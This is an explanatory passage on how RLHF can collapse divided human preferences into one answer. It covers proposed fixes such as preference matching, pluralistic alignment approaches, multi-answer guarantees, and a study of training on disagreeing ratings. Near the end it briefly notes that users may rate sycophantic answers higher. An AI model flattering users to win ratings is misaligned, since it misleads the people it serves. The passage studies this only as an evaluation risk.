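As the earlier 73-to-27 example showed, a small β can make the trained model give one answer almost every time when people are split, even if the reward model predicts every vote share exactly. If 60% of people prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.405. When the starting model gives each answer half the time, the trained model gives *a* 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1.

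### Preference collapse

The starting model matters as well as β. In the best policy, the odds of giving *a* instead of *b* are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). For the same 60/40 pair, the trained policy gives *a* this often:

| How often the starting model gives *a* | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

If the starting model rarely gives *a*, the policy trained at β = 1 gives the minority's answer 86% of the time. If the starting model already favours *a*, the minority's answer becomes even rarer.

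Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace preference collapse, in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences, to a lopsided starting model, a separate cause from a small β. Neither a perfect reward model nor replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family prevents this collapse, and stopping training early only reduces it.

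Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, to see how lopsided the starting models' probabilities are. In many pairs, the starting model was far more likely to write one answer than the other, while the reward model's predictions were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so if each token has a probability of one half, an answer ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely.

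However, this test compares exact texts, and a long answer can be worded in many ways. A model may be very unlikely to write one particular text and still often express the opinion in it. The results therefore don't show how much more often these models express some opinions than others.

### Matching the policy to the reward model

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that makes the policy reproduce the reward model's probabilities. Their method, preference matching, maximises

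average of [r(a) − log π(a)]

The average of −log π(a) is the policy's entropy, which increases as the policy spreads its probability over more answers. The best policy is

π(a) = exp(r(a)) / Z

With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a 60/40 vote leads to a 60/40 split in the policy's answers, whatever the starting model does.

Essentially no other term that depends only on π(a) has this effect. Call the added term R(π). At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, which means that r + R(π) + π · R′(π) must be the same for every answer. Matching requires r to equal log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

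log π + R(π) + π · R′(π) = constant

and the solution is R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The two constants have no influence on training, because C₁ adds the same amount for every policy and the average of C₂/π is C₂ times the number of possible answers.

The method produced unnatural text when applied directly to a language model. Perplexity, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the tokens it writes, was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suggest this happens because almost all possible token sequences are meaningless, and the entropy term encourages the policy to spread probability over them too. They therefore apply the entropy term only where the starting model's probability is above a threshold, and keep a KL penalty elsewhere.

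They tested this version on HH-RLHF by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing the policy's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's. The average KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The remaining mismatch is large. For Llama-2-7B, it is about the same as that of a policy that always gives an answer with a predicted 21% chance of winning.

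The Llama model's answers became more than twice as long. Its entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is meant to increase variety. These figures appear to be averages per token, so the longer answers may still vary more overall.

Even perfect matching wouldn't always reproduce people's views. Suppose *b* can be worded in three equally good ways and *a* in only one. People prefer *a* to each wording of *b* by 60% to 40%, but the matched policy gives *a* only a third of the time because each wording of *b* counts as a separate answer.

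Matching also relies on a single reward function. In the earlier example of people who want either long or short summaries, every pairwise vote is tied. The matched policy therefore writes a medium summary a third of the time, although only 4.7% of people would choose that length if they saw all three.

### Three ways to answer a divided population

Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. For these, a model could give each view as often as people in a chosen population do, but *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) also describes models that present a range of views or follow a view that the user specifies.

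Suppose someone asks whether schools should ban smartphones, and 60% of people support a ban. A model that presents a range of views would give the cases for and against a ban in one answer. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people agree with it. Developers can rule out answers on other grounds, such as safety.

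This approach suits advice and contested questions, where a single confident answer could sway the user's judgement. It risks false balance, making a fringe view look as well supported as a mainstream one. Reporting how much support each view has would help, though Sorensen and colleagues note that language models do this poorly. The approach also requires a long answer, so it doesn't work when the user wants a yes or no.

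*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several views by itself. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with others trained for particular communities and needed another model to summarise their answers.

Steerable pluralism, in which the model follows a specified view, works well when the user has said what they want. A campaigner drafting a speech in favour of a ban, for example, has little use for a balanced essay. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steering. Developers have to decide which views a model may adopt. A broad label such as "conservative" can also lead the model to produce a stereotype instead of what people in that group think.

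A model that answers in proportion to the population would support the ban in 60% of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues call this distributional pluralism. It is useful for simulating a population, for example to test a survey before running it. It needs a defined population and data on how often people give each answer, which rarely exist for open-ended questions. Vote shares aren't quite the same as these data, because they record which of two answers people prefer, not what people would say themselves.

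Proportional answers serve individual users poorly, since each user usually sees only one answer. If all users want an answer that agrees with them, always supporting the ban satisfies the 60% who support it. Sampling in proportion satisfies only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), because the answer each person gets doesn't depend on their own view.

Proportional sampling is also unsuitable for factual questions, as Rafailov and colleagues' example of a common misconception showed, and for dangerous requests. If 5% of people wanted a model to give instructions for making a weapon, it would do so on average once in every 20 requests, and someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers, but developers then have to decide which answers are reasonable, because a distribution of preferences can't determine that.

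### Letting the user choose

Another option is to show several answers and let the user pick one. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, work out how well this can serve a divided population. They prove that a developer can always train a policy so that, if it writes k answers independently, a randomly chosen user likes at least one of them as much as a rival model's single answer with probability at least

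k/(k + 1)

This is 50% for one answer, 67% for two, 80% for four and 90% for nine.

The proof uses a game with k + 1 players, who each choose a policy for writing one answer. A player wins if a random user prefers their answer to all the others. Cai and Zheng show that the game has an equilibrium in which all the players use the same policy and none can gain by switching. Each player then wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. A player who switched to a rival policy would do no better, so the other k answers together win or tie at least k/(k + 1) of the time. No method can guarantee more, because if people choose at random, the rival policy's answer wins exactly 1/(k + 1) of the time.

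Suppose each person always chooses the answer they prefer in the 60/40 pair. Nash learning then always gives *a*, so a second sample is also *a*, and 40% of people would still prefer a rival that gives *b*. The equilibrium policy for two answers gives *a* 55% of the time. At least one of its two answers matches or beats the rival's 88% of the time, whichever answer the rival gives. As the number of answers, k, increases, this policy moves towards an even split rather than the population's 60/40 split.

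Independent sampling is wasteful here because it produces the same answer twice about half the time, while showing *a* and *b* once each would satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng still prefer it because developers can generate independent samples in parallel with an ordinary language model, whereas the number of possible sets of answers grows exponentially with k. Cai and Zheng's worst-case guarantee is the same for both designs.

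The guarantee assumes that the user, or a program choosing for them, reliably picks the best answer. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that people may not want to read many answers and that an automatic selector may make mistakes. If the selector always picks what the majority likes, the minority gains nothing from the extra answers.

The comparison also favours the model that gives several answers, because the other model gives only one. If the other model gives the same number of independent answers, the guarantee drops back to 50%. A policy trained for nine answers has a guarantee of only 10% if the user sees one, so developers need to know in advance how many they will show. The guarantee covers whatever people prefer, including harmful answers, so it needs the same limits as proportional sampling.

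Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models. Their training method for this setting either has a guarantee only in the limit of infinite training or requires the developer to keep many earlier versions of the policy.

### Training on every rating

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how ways of handling disagreement between raters affect trained models. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rate five answers that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (how well the answer recognised the user's emotions). On average, 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

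The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The baseline was the same models without this training:

| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
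| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| First person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |

Keeping every rating on the five-point scale reduced the toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.242. This was 53% more than using the most common rating (0.158) and 22% more than using the two-point scale (0.198).

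Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. However, averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though an average doesn't show how much people disagreed. An average of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5.

The majority-vote result may also reflect the small samples more than majority voting itself. With about three people choosing among five ratings, there is often no most common rating, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. This could explain why majority voting did barely better than using the first person's rating.

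The methods probably also had different amounts of training data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, about three per answer. Keeping only the answers on which everyone agreed would have left roughly 260 answers. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so part of its disadvantage may come from having less data. A fairer test would give every method the same number of training examples.

All the models in this experiment were ordinary DPO models, each with a single implicit reward function. The results support keeping individual ratings, or at least averaging them, but the experiment didn't test whether several reward functions would do better.

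### How groups of raters differed

The study reports that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, so the differences in ratings are smaller than they sound. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating, a comparable man would have a 45% chance. If a White participant had a 50% chance of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, a Black participant would have a 59% chance, and if a liberal had a 50% chance, a conservative would have a 56% chance.

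The researchers also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the scores of models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 0.046. These effects are smaller than the effect of keeping every rating instead of using only the most common one.

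Members of the same group also often disagreed. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on one group's ratings therefore represents a mixture of the group's differing views. *PluriHarms* found that, besides demographic labels, raters' experience of toxicity and their education helped explain why they disagreed.

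### Choosing a measure that can show a benefit

GPT-4o-mini applied one standard of toxicity to every answer. If it rates answers as toxic that a group finds harmless, a model that represented the group perfectly would get a worse score. The study can therefore show whether training made models less toxic by that standard, but not whether they represented people more accurately.

Accuracy against majority labels has a similar limitation, because it doesn't measure how confident a reward model is. Suppose people split 60/40 on every pair in a test. One reward model predicts 60% for the more popular answer, and another predicts 99%. Both match the majority on every pair, so both score 100%. If accuracy is measured against individual votes instead, both score 60%.

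The calibration check described earlier for model-generated votes, which compares predicted vote shares with actual ones, does distinguish them. However, a model can be calibrated without identifying which pairs divide people. Suppose half of the pairs split 90/10 in favour of the first answer and the other half split 30/70. A model that predicts 60% for the first answer every time is calibrated, since the average vote share is 60%, but its predictions don't distinguish the two kinds of pair.

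The cross-entropy loss on new individual votes shows both problems. In the 60/40 test, it averages 0.67 for the model that predicts 60% and 1.85 for the model that predicts 99%. In the mixed test, predicting 60% every time gives a loss of 0.67, while predicting the correct share for each pair gives 0.47. The loss can't reach zero in either test, because individual votes remain unpredictable when people are divided. Developers should therefore compare models' losses on the same votes rather than judge one loss by itself.

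These measures apply to the reward model, so developers need to test the policy's answers too. The right test depends on what the policy is for:

| Aim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Present a range of views | Share of reasonable views that the answer includes, and how many unreasonable ones it adds |
| Follow a specified view | Whether people who hold that view find the answer faithful to it |
| Mirror a population | Distance between the policy's distribution of answers and the population's |
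| Offer several answers | How often users find one they like, and how long choosing takes |

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* names two widely used benchmarks for how well a model mirrors a population, OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA. Both are based on survey questions, and a model that matches survey answers may still represent the same views unfairly in a long conversation.

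An overall win rate can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose a new model wins 60% of comparisons with the old one among 80% of users, but only 35% among the rest. Its overall win rate is 55%, which looks like an improvement for everyone. Reporting results for each group would reveal the harm if the developer knows which groups to check. Using a language model as the judge makes the harm harder to see, because such judges often pick a clear winner when people are divided.

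None of the experiments in this section measured how well a trained model served users of a deployed product. The PRISM-X experiment came closer, because its participants talked to the trained models. A live test could randomly assign users to a standard model or one that presents several views, then ask them weeks later whether its answers had been useful. Immediate ratings alone could be misleading because, as in PRISM-X, users may give higher ratings to sycophantic answers.
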